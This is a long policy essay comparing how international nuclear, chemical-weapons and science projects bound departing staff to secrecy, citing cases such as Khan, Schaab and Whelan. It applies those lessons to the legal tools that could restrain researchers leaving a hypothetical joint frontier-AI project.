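Three of his colleagues had already broken secrecy on purpose. When Charles de Gaulle visited Ottawa in July 1944, Guéron, Auger and Goldschmidt arranged a private meeting of a few minutes so that he could learn about the bomb, because they thought the leader of Free France had to know. Nobody seems to have punished them for it.

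### What the French scientists did at home

In May 1945 the French government told Joliot to begin work on atomic energy, and he turned to Auger for help. The British assured Groves that Auger would not join the work itself and would step in only to correct a serious mistake. That was a strange reassurance, because warnings about mistakes are among the most useful help a team can get when it is repeating others' work. Groves and his British colleague James Chadwick trusted Auger's integrity, but they realised that his first loyalty was to France.

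The other scientists joined France's new Atomic Energy Commission. Kowarski had led the construction of ZEEP, Canada's first reactor, which started up in September 1945. He then led the construction of ZOE, France's first reactor, which also used heavy water and started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt had worked in Chicago and Montreal, where he studied how to extract plutonium. His team separated France's first few milligrams in November 1949.

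France did not test a bomb until 1960. That date is weak evidence of how well the scientists kept their secrets, because French governments committed to a weapon only in the 1950s.

As members of a British project, the French scientists owed it secrecy. But Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1911 covered only offences committed on British territory, or elsewhere by British officers or subjects, so it did not apply to a Frenchman who explained plutonium chemistry in Paris. France could have stopped him, but it benefited from what he shared. No published agreement seems to have barred the scientists from working for the French programme.

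Joliot told an employee of the American embassy that the British had told him a lot and the Americans he met had told him almost nothing, which gave Groves some comfort. American officials had kept most of their work from the French, and this protected it better than any promise of silence.

The Quebec Agreement did not last. Minutes published by the US State Department show officials from the three governments discussing a replacement after the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had visited Washington. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off even the British, and the governments formally replaced the Quebec Agreement in January 1948. The scientists' know-how, which the agreement was meant to protect, was still useful by then.

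### The security rules of the Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands wrote much more detailed rules when they combined their work on gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. They signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 and set up the company Urenco under it. The treaty, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), has a three-page security annex.

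Under the annex, each country protects shared secrets with the rules it applies to its own secrets of the same grade, and those rules must meet a common minimum. A conversion table matches the British grade "Secret" with "Geheim" in German and Dutch. Visitors to restricted areas need clearance from their own state, which must accredit them in writing beforehand. A committee with one member from each country must agree unanimously before any information from the project leaves the three countries.

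Only the country where a secret is disclosed may investigate and prosecute the disclosure. The other two may send it evidence, and it must tell them whether it has started proceedings and how they ended. The *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (1970, in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad) was signed by the three governments on the same day and contains nearly the same rule. The agreement was due to run for only twelve months, but its protection of exchanged information continued after that.

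The full treaty also keeps the security rules in force if a partner withdraws, until the governments agree otherwise. Its drafters made no similar plan for departing employees, who owed only what national law and their own contracts required.

### Abdul Qadeer Khan

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory, in May 1972. FDO was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He soon began visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, although his clearance did not cover everything he saw there. In autumn 1974 he spent 16 days in a restricted part of the site translating German centrifuge designs into Dutch.

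The treaty's rule on visitors was of little use against Khan. It dealt mainly with people sent from one partner country to another, and he was already inside the Dutch part of the project, working for a subcontractor.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and a few months later Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. That December he went to Pakistan for what he said was a holiday, and resigned from there.

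Khan took centrifuge designs and a list of companies that supplied the parts. The list may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could buy many components it could not make. He soon ran his own enrichment programme, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan could make uranium for weapons.

Khan lacked some of the technical details he needed, so he wrote from Pakistan to Veerman and another former colleague to ask for them. Prosecutors in Amsterdam based their case on these letters, and in November 1983 a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because Khan had not properly received the summons. Prosecutors did not try again, and no court ever ruled on whether he had stolen the designs.

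The Dutch may have had an earlier chance to stop him. Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the authorities had considered arresting Khan in 1975, but that the CIA had asked them to let him go and watch him. If he was right, the Dutch gave way to an ally outside the project. Under the treaty, only they could prosecute Khan, although British and West German secrets were also at stake.

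The treaty did not cover Khan once he was in Pakistan. It gave the power to prosecute a leak to the partner on whose territory it took place, and he spoke to his new staff outside all three countries. Pakistan treated him as a national hero. It pardoned him in 2004, after he confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries, and never let foreign investigators question him.

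Centrifuge designs also stay useful far longer than methods of training AI models. Iran was still running thousands of machines descended from an early 1970s Dutch design four decades after Khan left Almelo. If such a design loses half its value every 20 years, it still has 84% of its original value after five years.

### Germans who helped Iraq

Khan is Urenco's famous case, but we can learn more about know-how from the case of former employees of MAN, a German contractor. In the late 1980s, several of its centrifuge specialists helped Iraq try to enrich uranium for a bomb. They brought drawings and spent time in Iraq helping engineers solve problems.

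One of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, fled to Brazil when German prosecutors pursued him. Brazil refused to extradite him because it considered the offence political. He later returned to Germany, where a court convicted him of treason in 1999, about a decade after the sale.

The partner governments later tightened their rules on who could learn the secrets. An agreement published by the UK Government let the French company Areva take a share in ETC, the firm that designs and builds Urenco's centrifuges. It protects classified information "however communicated", including information built into equipment. Each of the four governments still enforces the rules through its own national agency. The French enrichment plant uses the centrifuges as sealed units, so its operators do not need to know how ETC designs them.

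### Inspectors who learn other countries' secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into chemical plants and military sites, where they can learn industrial secrets. States would not let them in without some assurance about what they would do with those secrets afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids OPCW staff to disclose confidential information even after they leave the organisation, with no time limit.

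The annex also requires each employee to sign a secrecy agreement that covers the job and the five years after it. The organisation's standard contract, reproduced in OPCW (2015), sets the same period. It is unclear what happens after that, but the most natural reading is that the personal contract ends and the treaty duty continues. A former inspector would then still have an obligation, but the organisation could no longer enforce it as a contract.

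The OPCW controls quite strictly what its staff learn while they work there. Under its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2019), staff may see only what their duties require, and the organisation records each time they open confidential material, which helps investigators work out who could have leaked a document. It must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that state's territory. Outside experts and laboratories also need secrecy agreements and receive as little information as the task allows.

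The OPCW's director-general can discipline staff and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A prosecution is possible only if a country has a suitable law and can bring the person to court. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, makes it a crime to disclose certain information about a business if it was obtained under the act or the convention, for as long as the business exists. Member states promise only to cooperate with the OPCW's investigations "to the extent possible", and the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff.

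According to the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, a working group preparing for the organisation's creation noted the importance of "credible and reliable sanctions" for serious breaches and suggested that states could make more specific commitments in agreements with it.

The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, similarly bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The staff regulations extend this duty past the end of employment. As at the OPCW, punishing a former inspector would depend on a waiver of immunity and a willing national court. There seems to be no public record of a former IAEA inspector being prosecuted for leaking secrets.

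States that host inspections have protections beyond that duty. A government can reject an inspector the IAEA proposes. When the agency began inspecting centrifuge plants in the 1980s, it agreed with Urenco's governments and others on short-notice visits along approved routes, so that inspectors could check for undeclared activity without learning how the machines worked.

### A former OPCW inspector

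The sanctions were tested after the OPCW investigated a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the investigating team, wrote most of its first draft report. He left at the end of August 2018, when his contract expired. In March 2019 the OPCW published its final report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

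Whelan believed that the organisation had left out evidence, including the opinion of German toxicologists who doubted that chlorine had killed the victims. He wrote to the director-general, who reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In May 2019 a website published an internal engineering study that questioned whether the gas cylinders at Douma had fallen from the air. The OPCW investigated Whelan and the study's author.

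The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) accused both men of serious and deliberate breaches. Investigators interviewed 29 people and found that the study's author had given professors at a university a USB drive of highly protected files. They also found that Whelan had discussed protected information with staff who did not need to know it, partly after he had left. They did not have enough evidence to say that either man had put the study online.

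The only remedies in that report were more staff training, yearly written confirmations and a review of the rules. Whelan (2026) says the director-general also barred him for life from working for the organisation again. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported in 2020 that both men might face legal action, but no prosecution seems to have followed.

Whelan appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000. He had asked for €350,000, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026). Whelan says the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction.

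Whelan says the ruling vindicates his wider complaint. Al-Bab, which is strongly critical of him, replies that the case was about disciplinary procedure and did not consider what happened in Douma. Al-Bab's argument is stronger. It also notes that the final report dealt with most of the material Whelan accused the OPCW of suppressing, and that in 2023 a separate OPCW team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter for the attack.

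But the outcome weakens the case for relying on secrecy agreements. Whelan's alleged breaches fell within the five years his agreement covered, and the organisation had records and witnesses, yet it still ended up paying him. An international body also has to treat a former employee fairly, which takes years. Know-how that halves in value every six months would be nearly worthless by the time such an appeal ended.

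Whelan wanted to challenge his employer's conclusions, and the same duty that protects a chemical company's trade secrets covered that too. Like the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, he said he was raising a concern. A confidentiality regime needs a trusted person outside the chain of command who can hear such concerns, even those that turn out to be wrong.

### Projects that publish

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, mostly avoids these difficulties because its founding convention, signed in 1953, bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Kowarski, who had gone home from Montreal knowing wartime secrets, joined its staff in 1954.

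Thousands of visiting scientists use CERN each year, and many of its employees are on short contracts. Some of what they learn is know-how, such as how to build and run superconducting magnets. The member states want them to take it home, so CERN needs few rules about departures. When it ended cooperation with Russia in November 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine, it closed off future access and had no secrets to recover.

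ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a better comparison in one respect, because its members include the United States, China and Russia, along with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Its 2006 agreement distinguishes between two kinds of knowledge:

- **Generated knowledge** comes out of the project. Members license it to each other free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, and on equal terms for commercial fusion.
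- **Background knowledge** is what a member or its companies already had, or developed elsewhere. They must license the parts that ITER needs, but confidential manufacturing methods get more protection, and a company can ask for payment if others want to use them commercially.

The ITER Organization owns inventions made by its staff, including secondees, so a secondee who goes home cannot claim one for their home laboratory. But that laboratory can use the invention for public fusion research under its government's licence. Because the results are shared this way, secondees can also take their know-how home.

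The members also spread the manufacturing work so that each would learn from it. Several of them made superconductor for the same set of magnets, although ordering it all from one supplier would have been simpler. This openness made the project slower and more expensive. They could share what they knew partly because a working fusion power station was still decades away, and nobody expected the first country to build one to gain a military advantage.

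### Who could hold them to it

The table compares the duties that former staff of these projects had.

| Project | Duty after leaving | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic project | Secrecy under British and Canadian law | Britain and Canada, mainly on their own soil | French scientists helped build France's first reactor and separate its first plutonium |
| Urenco | Secrecy under national law and the person's contract | The partner country where the leak happened | A Dutch court overturned Khan's conviction; a German court convicted Schaab |
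| OPCW | Secrecy with no end date, plus a five-year agreement | The director-general, or a national court if he waives immunity | The OPCW sanctioned Whelan, then lost at the tribunal |
| IAEA | Secrecy with no end date | The director general, or a national court after a waiver | No public prosecution of a former inspector |
| CERN | Very little for scientific results | Rarely needed | Scientists take their skills home |
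| ITER | Secrecy for confidential background knowledge | ITER, its members and the companies that own the knowledge | Members share the results |

Schaab's case went better for the injured country than Khan's because Germany was also Schaab's home. He had reasons to go back, and a German court could try him when he did. Khan and the French scientists went home to governments that wanted what they knew. A promise would bind a participant like that only if it mattered to the home state too.

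France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement, so it had no reason to keep to it. Joliot's request for full collaboration looked like blackmail to Groves, but if France had joined, it would have made the same promise about third parties as Britain and would have lost something by breaking it. It would also have learned much more, and Washington was not willing to take that risk with France in 1945 or with Britain a year later.

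## Would any of these tools bind staff of a joint AI project?

Suppose the United States, China and several European countries build frontier AI together at a site in the Netherlands, through an international organisation with its own staff rules. The organisation also takes secondees from national laboratories, uses contractors' engineers and receives visitors. No such project exists, but most of the law that would decide what these people may do after they leave is already in place.

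### Courts, tribunals and borders

The founding treaty would almost certainly give the project immunity from national courts, so that no member could control it through its own judges. A researcher who objected to the project's rules on later jobs therefore couldn't sue it in a Dutch court. Officials of the International Labour Organization can't take labour disputes to national courts for the same reason, and have an independent tribunal instead (ILO 2015).

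Other international bodies can use the International Labour Organization's (ILO) Administrative Tribunal if the ILO's governing body approves, and CERN has done so, according to International Law Observer's *Respondent Organizations*. The *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* lets current and former officials file complaints. They must first use up the organisation's internal appeals and then file within 90 days of the final decision. Filing doesn't suspend that decision, so a researcher who challenged a twelve-month ban on joining a competitor would probably still be waiting for judgment when the ban ended.

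The project could not use the tribunal against her, because the tribunal hears complaints from staff, not employers. If she ignored the ban, the project would have to ask a national court to stop her. An organisation that sues generally gives up its immunity from related counterclaims.

People the project does not employ are in a worse position. *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) concerned two men who had worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt through outside companies. According to Lexploria, when their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the agency in a German labour court, arguing that German law had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity and won. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the men's right to a court, partly because they could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the companies that supplied them.

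Not everyone has such an alternative. The ILO tribunal has refused to hear a complaint from a rejected applicant for a job at the European Patent Office, according to Lexploria's account of a later case. Secondees and visitors could also have nowhere to appeal, so a project that wanted to restrain them would need to provide a forum.

Which country's law governs a researcher's contract also depends on the employer. The project's direct employees would be under its staff rules, so Dutch limits on noncompetes would not protect them. A researcher on loan keeps their contract with their home laboratory. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a temporary posting does not change the law that protects an employee, so Chinese law would normally still govern the contract of a researcher on loan from Beijing. A contracting firm can choose a favorable law for its staff contracts, but its employees keep the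 mandatory protections of the place where they habitually work.

Member governments might also hire local staff for their delegations. Agence Europe's *Third country immunity on labour law is limited* (2012) reports an EU ruling that a foreign state cannot claim immunity in a dispute with an embassy employee whose work involves no public powers. The state also cannot use a clause signed before the dispute to move the case to its own courts.

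A judgment is of little use unless a court where the researcher now lives will enforce it. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention obliges its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments. The EU and Britain have joined, but by 2025 the United States had signed without ratifying and China had done neither. The convention also excludes interim orders, which matter most when a restraint lasts only a few months. Arbitration awards can be enforced in more countries, because the New York Convention of 1958 covers China, the United States and nearly all of Europe. But China applies it only to commercial disputes, and probably wouldn't count a dispute over a researcher's next job as one.

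### Promises not to hire

Members could avoid having to sue researchers by restraining employers instead. Every participating laboratory would promise not to hire project staff for a year after they left.

Competition law usually forbids companies to agree not to recruit each other's staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over such agreements. In 2015 four of the companies agreed to pay $415 million to settle an employee lawsuit. The EU's Article 101 voids agreements between businesses that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring wider benefits.

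The most useful recent case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026). In April 2020 Portugal's professional football league and its clubs announced that no club would hire a player who had ended his contract because of the pandemic. The Portuguese competition authority found that this broke the law, and a Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. The judges called the agreement a manifest restriction of competition but left the Portuguese court to decide whether restricting competition was its object. If it was, regulators do not have to prove any harm, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

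If the agreement avoids that label, the clubs can still defend it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026), they must show that it served a legitimate public interest, that the means were genuinely necessary and that the effects went no further than they had to. Keeping dangerous AI methods from spreading is at least as good a reason as finishing a football season. A one-year promise covering the people who had seen those methods might pass, but a five-year promise covering every employee probably would not.

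Governments would face less legal risk if they put the duty not to hire into a treaty and national law, because Article 101 applies to businesses. But EU countries may not use their own laws to undermine EU competition rules, so the EU itself should probably be a party to the treaty. A promise not to hire would also not cover secondees, since their laboratories already employ them.

### Tools and participants

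The table shows whether each tool would be valid for each of the four kinds of participant and who could enforce it, assuming the treaty adds no special provisions.

| Tool | Secondee | Direct employee | Contractor's employee | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete or garden leave | Nearly useless, because the home laboratory is both employer and rival | Staff rules could include one, but only a national court could stop the new job | Valid if the governing law allows it; the contractor sues | Usually none |
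| Trade-secret law | Valid; the project sues, normally in the home state | Valid; the project sues where the person now lives | Valid; the contractor or the project sues | Valid if the visitor accepted a duty of confidence |
| Deferred pay | Valid for money the project holds, but the home state can refund it | Valid; the project withholds it and the tribunal can review that | Valid if the contractor agrees to hold it, but doubtful in California | Little or no pay to withhold |
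| Secrecy duty | The host can prosecute if the person returns; the home state only if its law protects the project's secrets | The same | The host, and the contractor's state if its law applies | Mainly the host, during the visit |
| Export controls | The licensing state, more easily against the laboratory than the person | The licensing state | The licensing state, most easily if the person is its citizen | The licensing state, before the visit |
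| Exit approval | The home state, before the posting and after the return | The home state, when the person is there | The home state, when the person is there | The home state, before each trip |

A visitor is hard to restrain after the visit, but the project can easily control what the visitor sees. The duration and scope of each tool depend less on the type of participant.

| Tool | How long it lasts | What it covers |
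|---|---|---|
| Noncompete or garden leave | Usually up to two years | Everything the person knows, including know-how, as far as a new job would use it |
| Trade-secret law | Until the secret becomes public | Files and specific secrets |
| Deferred pay | Until the last payment | Know-how too, if joining a rival costs the person the money |
| Secrecy duty | Often no end date | Files and specific secrets |
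| Export controls | While the control is in force | Controlled technology, including what a person says aloud |
| Exit approval | No reported end date | Work abroad, but not conversations from home |

### A Chinese secondee returns to Beijing

A Beijing laboratory lends a researcher to the project for two years. He helps oversee three large training runs, then returns to his old job in Beijing.

He hasn't changed employers, so an ordinary noncompete wouldn't restrict him. The project could make him promise to stay away from frontier training for a year, but Chinese noncompete law deals with promises between an employee and an employer, and the project never employed him. It could sue in China for misuse of trade secrets, but to win, it would have to describe its secrets to a Chinese court and show that the laboratory was using them, and most of the witnesses would be his colleagues. The project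 could also keep any pay it held in escrow, but his laboratory could reimburse him.

The Dutch could prosecute him for breaking a secrecy duty if he ever came back. Other members could sanction his laboratory, but they would be punishing a project partner whose other secondees were still working in the Netherlands.

China's own controls mostly restrict knowledge leaving the country. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. An account linked to the state broadcaster said that most AI technology would stay free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered.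 If explaining a listed method to foreign colleagues counted as an export, the Beijing laboratory would have to register before its secondee could explain one. The proposed list would not restrict the knowledge he brought back to China.

His know-how is fully useful to his laboratory from the day he arrives, so the only reliable way to limit what Beijing gains is to limit what he learns in the first place.

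### An American joins a laboratory in Abu Dhabi

An American engineer works at the Dutch site for a contractor based in Florida. She resigns to lead a training team at a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, which is not a member of the project.

Her contract includes a twelve-month noncompete under Florida law. A Florida judge would probably order her to comply, but a court in the United Arab Emirates would be unlikely to enforce the order. If she obeyed it and her know-how lost half its value every six months, the Abu Dhabi laboratory would miss out on 75% of that value. If she ignored the order, she would risk contempt proceedings on her next trip home.

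American trade-secret law applies to citizens abroad, so an American researcher who revealed a specific method in Abu Dhabi could face a lawsuit or prosecution at home. The law would not cover her general skill. American export law would not normally stop her from working there, unless Washington extended its rule on Americans in Chinese chip factories to AI work abroad.

The United States also has an unusually strong reason to enforce these rules and several ways to do it. The departing researcher probably has property, relatives and a pension there, and American chips are important to the laboratory that hires her. The US government could make chip licences conditional on not hiring former project staff for a year. The restraint would then fall on an employer that wants something from the United States, and outsiders can often see who works for a large laboratory.

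American officials might still decide not to act, and might even welcome the move if the Abu Dhabi laboratory were a partner of an American company. Enforcement could also be slow, as it was against the three men who helped an Emirati company break into phones. She could also give up her citizenship, although few people would do that for one job.

### A European joins a start-up in San Francisco

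A German researcher employed directly by the project resigns after three years to join a start-up in San Francisco. The staff rules require her to wait a year and entitle her to an allowance during that time, but she starts the new job the next month.

The project stops the allowance, but the start-up's shares are worth more to her. To keep her out of the job, it would have to sue in California, where a judge would almost certainly refuse to enforce the ban. She might then claim damages and legal fees under the state's 2024 law. Immunity might not protect the project, even if it had not sued. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that international organisations relying on the ordinary American statute on their immunity have only the immunity of a foreign government, which does not cover most commercial activity. The project's treaty could give it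 broader immunity.

American trade-secret law would help the project only if the researcher had copied files or threatened to reveal a secret. The German government may object to her leaving, but it has no power over an employer in San Francisco.

The US government does have power over both her and her employer. Unless she already has the right to work in the US, she needs a visa, which officials could refuse until the year had passed. Congress could also pass a law to carry out the treaty's waiting period. Federal law overrides state law, so a judge in San Francisco would then have to enforce the wait despite California's ban on noncompetes. Such a law would matter much more than any wording in her contract, but Congress would have to vote to keep foreign talent out of American companies.

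### The state that gains

The Chinese and German researchers both ended up in a country that benefited from what they knew, and only that country's government could effectively restrain them. The American moved somewhere her own government might not want her knowledge to go, and that government could still put pressure on her.

Call G what a state gains by letting a returning researcher use their know-how freely, L what it would lose if other members found out, and q the chance that they do. A state that follows only its own interest enforces the restraint if

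q × L > G.

If G is $500 million and q is 20%, L has to exceed $2.5 billion. A member might lose that much if the others expelled it in the middle of the project, while it still depended on their computing power and results. Near the end, it would lose little by being expelled, so enforcement would probably be weakest then, even though the project would need it most because most of the staff go home at that point.

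Members can reduce G by sharing the project's results. If every member is entitled to a training method, a secondee who explains it at home gives his state only what it could already have. Members would then care mainly about leaks to outsiders, which a state with an equal share has reason to prevent. But rivals give up a lot by sharing, and sharing does not remove every risk. A state could be entitled to a method but not to use it in a secret programme of its own, and a returning team's judgement would make such a programme much easier to run.

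Exit controls can help keep knowledge from outsiders. If China required its returned secondee to get approval for each trip abroad, he could not easily move to Abu Dhabi, and every other member would benefit. But these controls would help only after he had returned home with everything he had learned.

China would have to relax its exit controls before a Chinese researcher could take part. It would probably choose people it trusted to come back, and because some families reportedly need approval to travel, it could send a researcher abroad while keeping his wife and children at home. Other members should assume that he would have to brief officials on his return, as travelling AI executives reportedly do, even if he had signed the project's secrecy agreement in good faith.

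### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would vet staff. The paper notes that clearances can involve intrusive questions about money and private life, and can require staff to get approval before travelling to conferences abroad. One possible model it mentions is the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft programme in which allies get limited access and the American government gets the best capabilities first. That arrangement reduces what an ally's staff can take home, but makes the partnership less equal. It would also be much easier to enforce among allies than in a project with China.

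*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing, and suggests that states keep track of them to confirm that none are working on covert national projects. A list of that size is manageable for a joint project, which would know the names of everyone it had trained.

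*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would instead restrict the research itself, dividing it into controlled and prohibited kinds. It cites the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons data as a precedent. It also mentions the Alsos Mission, in which the Allies captured German nuclear scientists, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. Banning the research would solve much of the problem in member states, because returning researchers could not lawfully use their know-how there for anyone. Non-member states could still hire them.

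Forethought's proposed monopoly on training frontier models would have a similar effect, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* comes with draft treaty text. When comparing possible projects, Forethought notes that having more actors could make information security harder. It published the work in January 2026 as *The International AGI Project Series* and said it did not currently plan to pursue most of it further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the protection of algorithmic secrets as an open research problem, including how governments prevent former spies from defecting.

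### What a treaty could add

The treaty that founded Euratom, Europe's nuclear energy community, offers a better starting point than the Treaty of Almelo, under which the injured partners could only send evidence of a leak and wait. Article 194 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires people who learn protected information through Euratom to keep it secret even after they leave. Each member must treat a breach as a violation of its own secrecy laws, and must prosecute offenders within its jurisdiction if another member or the European Commission asks.

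Under a similar clause, the Chinese secondee's disclosure would be a crime in China. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what he had said, and a government that wanted the information could conclude that the evidence was too thin. The drafters of the rules for chemical weapons inspectors had a related question on their agenda, about using national courts against people who breach confidentiality. At one point they reported that nobody had made any further proposal, according to the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW.

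A duty covering researchers' later jobs would be easier to check. Members could agree to penalise any employer that put a former project researcher on frontier training within about a year. A committee could hear complaints against a state. According to the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty provides a similar commission for breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. The duty should also outlast a member's withdrawal, or a state could avoid it by leaving the project before its staff came home.

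International bodies already restrict the jobs their staff can take after leaving, mainly to prevent conflicts of interest. EU officials must tell their institution about new work for two years after they leave, and the institution can forbid the job or set conditions, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Annual information 2024* (2025). Under the European Central Bank's *Staff Rules* (2026), senior staff who supervised a bank must normally wait a year before joining it. For people who worked at the ECB for four years or less, the wait cannot exceed half the length of their employment.

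That cap, at half the length of a posting, would be a sensible protection for a joint project's staff, but it would weaken the restraint. If know-how loses half its value every six months, a researcher with a two-year posting could be made to wait at most a year, during which the know-how would lose 75% of its value. After a one-year posting, the longest wait would be six months, and the loss 50%. After a three-month visit, it would be six weeks, and the loss 16%, although three months may be enough to learn a valuable secret.

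**Paid leave.** The European Central Bank can pay a special monthly allowance to former staff who may not take a particular job. A joint project would need to pay much more. People at the frontier change jobs often, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) puts the OpenAI tenure of Anthropic's founding group at two to four years. If a project with 500 researchers keeps them for three years on average, about 167 leave each year. Paying each of them $1 million for a year's leave would cost $167 million annually. Six months' leave would cost half as much and withhold 50% of the value of what they know, compared with 75% for a full year, so the second six months add half as much as the first.

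Paying a secondee to stay at home does not prove that he is idle, since he could still meet his old team every day. It would be better to give him something useful to do for the year, such as teaching or working on safety standards, at an institution that other members can visit.

**Division of work.** The project can also limit what each person learns, which needs no help from a foreign court. It could write the permitted access into each job description, as the OPCW does. But dividing the work protects little if a member's returning staff can put the pieces back together. Suppose the training recipe has ten equally valuable parts and each person learns one, chosen at random. If a state's n returning researchers share everything, they can expect to cover

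1 − 0.9^n

of the recipe. Five people would cover 41% and twenty would cover 88%. If the project put all twenty in the same three parts, they could cover at most 30%.

Dividing up the research therefore works best when the project assigns people by nationality, but rivals would resent this, and it might make the treaty impossible to negotiate. Division would also slow the work, because someone who sees only one part is worse at spotting problems in the whole. A few leaders would still know nearly everything, and the project could ask them to accept longer paid leave.

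**Reporting of later jobs.** Former staff could tell the project about each new employer for two or three years. This would be cheap and would help with the duty on employers, but it would miss informal help. The European Patent Office's *Legal restrictions for former board members* (2019) describes a former appeal judge at the office who sat beside one side's representative at a hearing and whispered hints to him. The board allowed it, partly because he had not addressed the hearing himself and was free to work as a consultant. Former project staff could pass on know-how in the same way.

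The patent office's rules could still improve the wording of a secrecy duty. Its staff may not disclose or use professional secrets after they leave, according to IPPT's *Article 12*. A ban on use would cover a researcher who applied a secret method alone and never explained it. The office's president must also waive staff immunity when it obstructs justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation (IPPT's *Article 19*), whereas the head of the OPCW is permitted but not required to waive it.

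### Lost recruits and individual rights

The people a project most needs would lose the most from these clauses. Someone who changed jobs every three years and waited a year each time would spend a quarter of their career on leave. Full pay would not make up for that, since they would miss new tools and the chance to join a start-up early. The Michigan studies suggest that well-connected inventors are the most likely to move away from such restraints, and many would never apply to the project.

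A project could answer this by restraining fewer people for less time. It could give six months of paid leave to those who had seen the most valuable methods, similar to what some DeepMind staff already accept. It could also offer something rivals lack, such as more computing power than any single laboratory owns. If the treaty gave the project a monopoly on frontier training in member states, staff would have fewer competing jobs to give up, but treating them fairly would matter more.

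Restrictions on work also need a legal justification. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, says that limits on former officials' jobs must be necessary for a legitimate public interest and proportionate. A project that barred all departing staff from AI work for two years would have trouble meeting that standard. EPLAW's *Structural Reform of the Boards of Appeal of the EPO* (2016) reports that the European Patent Office's rule on later jobs ended up narrower than first proposed, applying to members of its appeal boards but not to examiners. Yet the Ombudsman has also urged the European Central Bank to apply its rules to more staff, so a restraint can also be too narrow.

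Secondees and visitors, like employees, would need the right to written reasons, to appeal to an independent panel and to ask for a waiver. Appeals would need to be quick, because a decision that took a year would come too late for someone on six months' leave. The clauses would also need an exception for reporting dangers, including to a person's own government, because the staff of a secret project might be the only people who knew of a danger.

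A more basic complaint is that these clauses restrain only governments that comply. A government that enforced the waiting period would lose months of its own researchers' work, while a rival member could officially place its researchers on leave and still use their advice in a classified laboratory. Job registers and inspections would catch a returning researcher who joined a well-known company, but probably not one who secretly joined a military programme. Members could insist on seeing former staff in person from time to time, and could watch for the large computing clusters that a secret programme would need. If they still thought a partner was likely to cheat, they would do better to keep its staff out of the most sensitive work.
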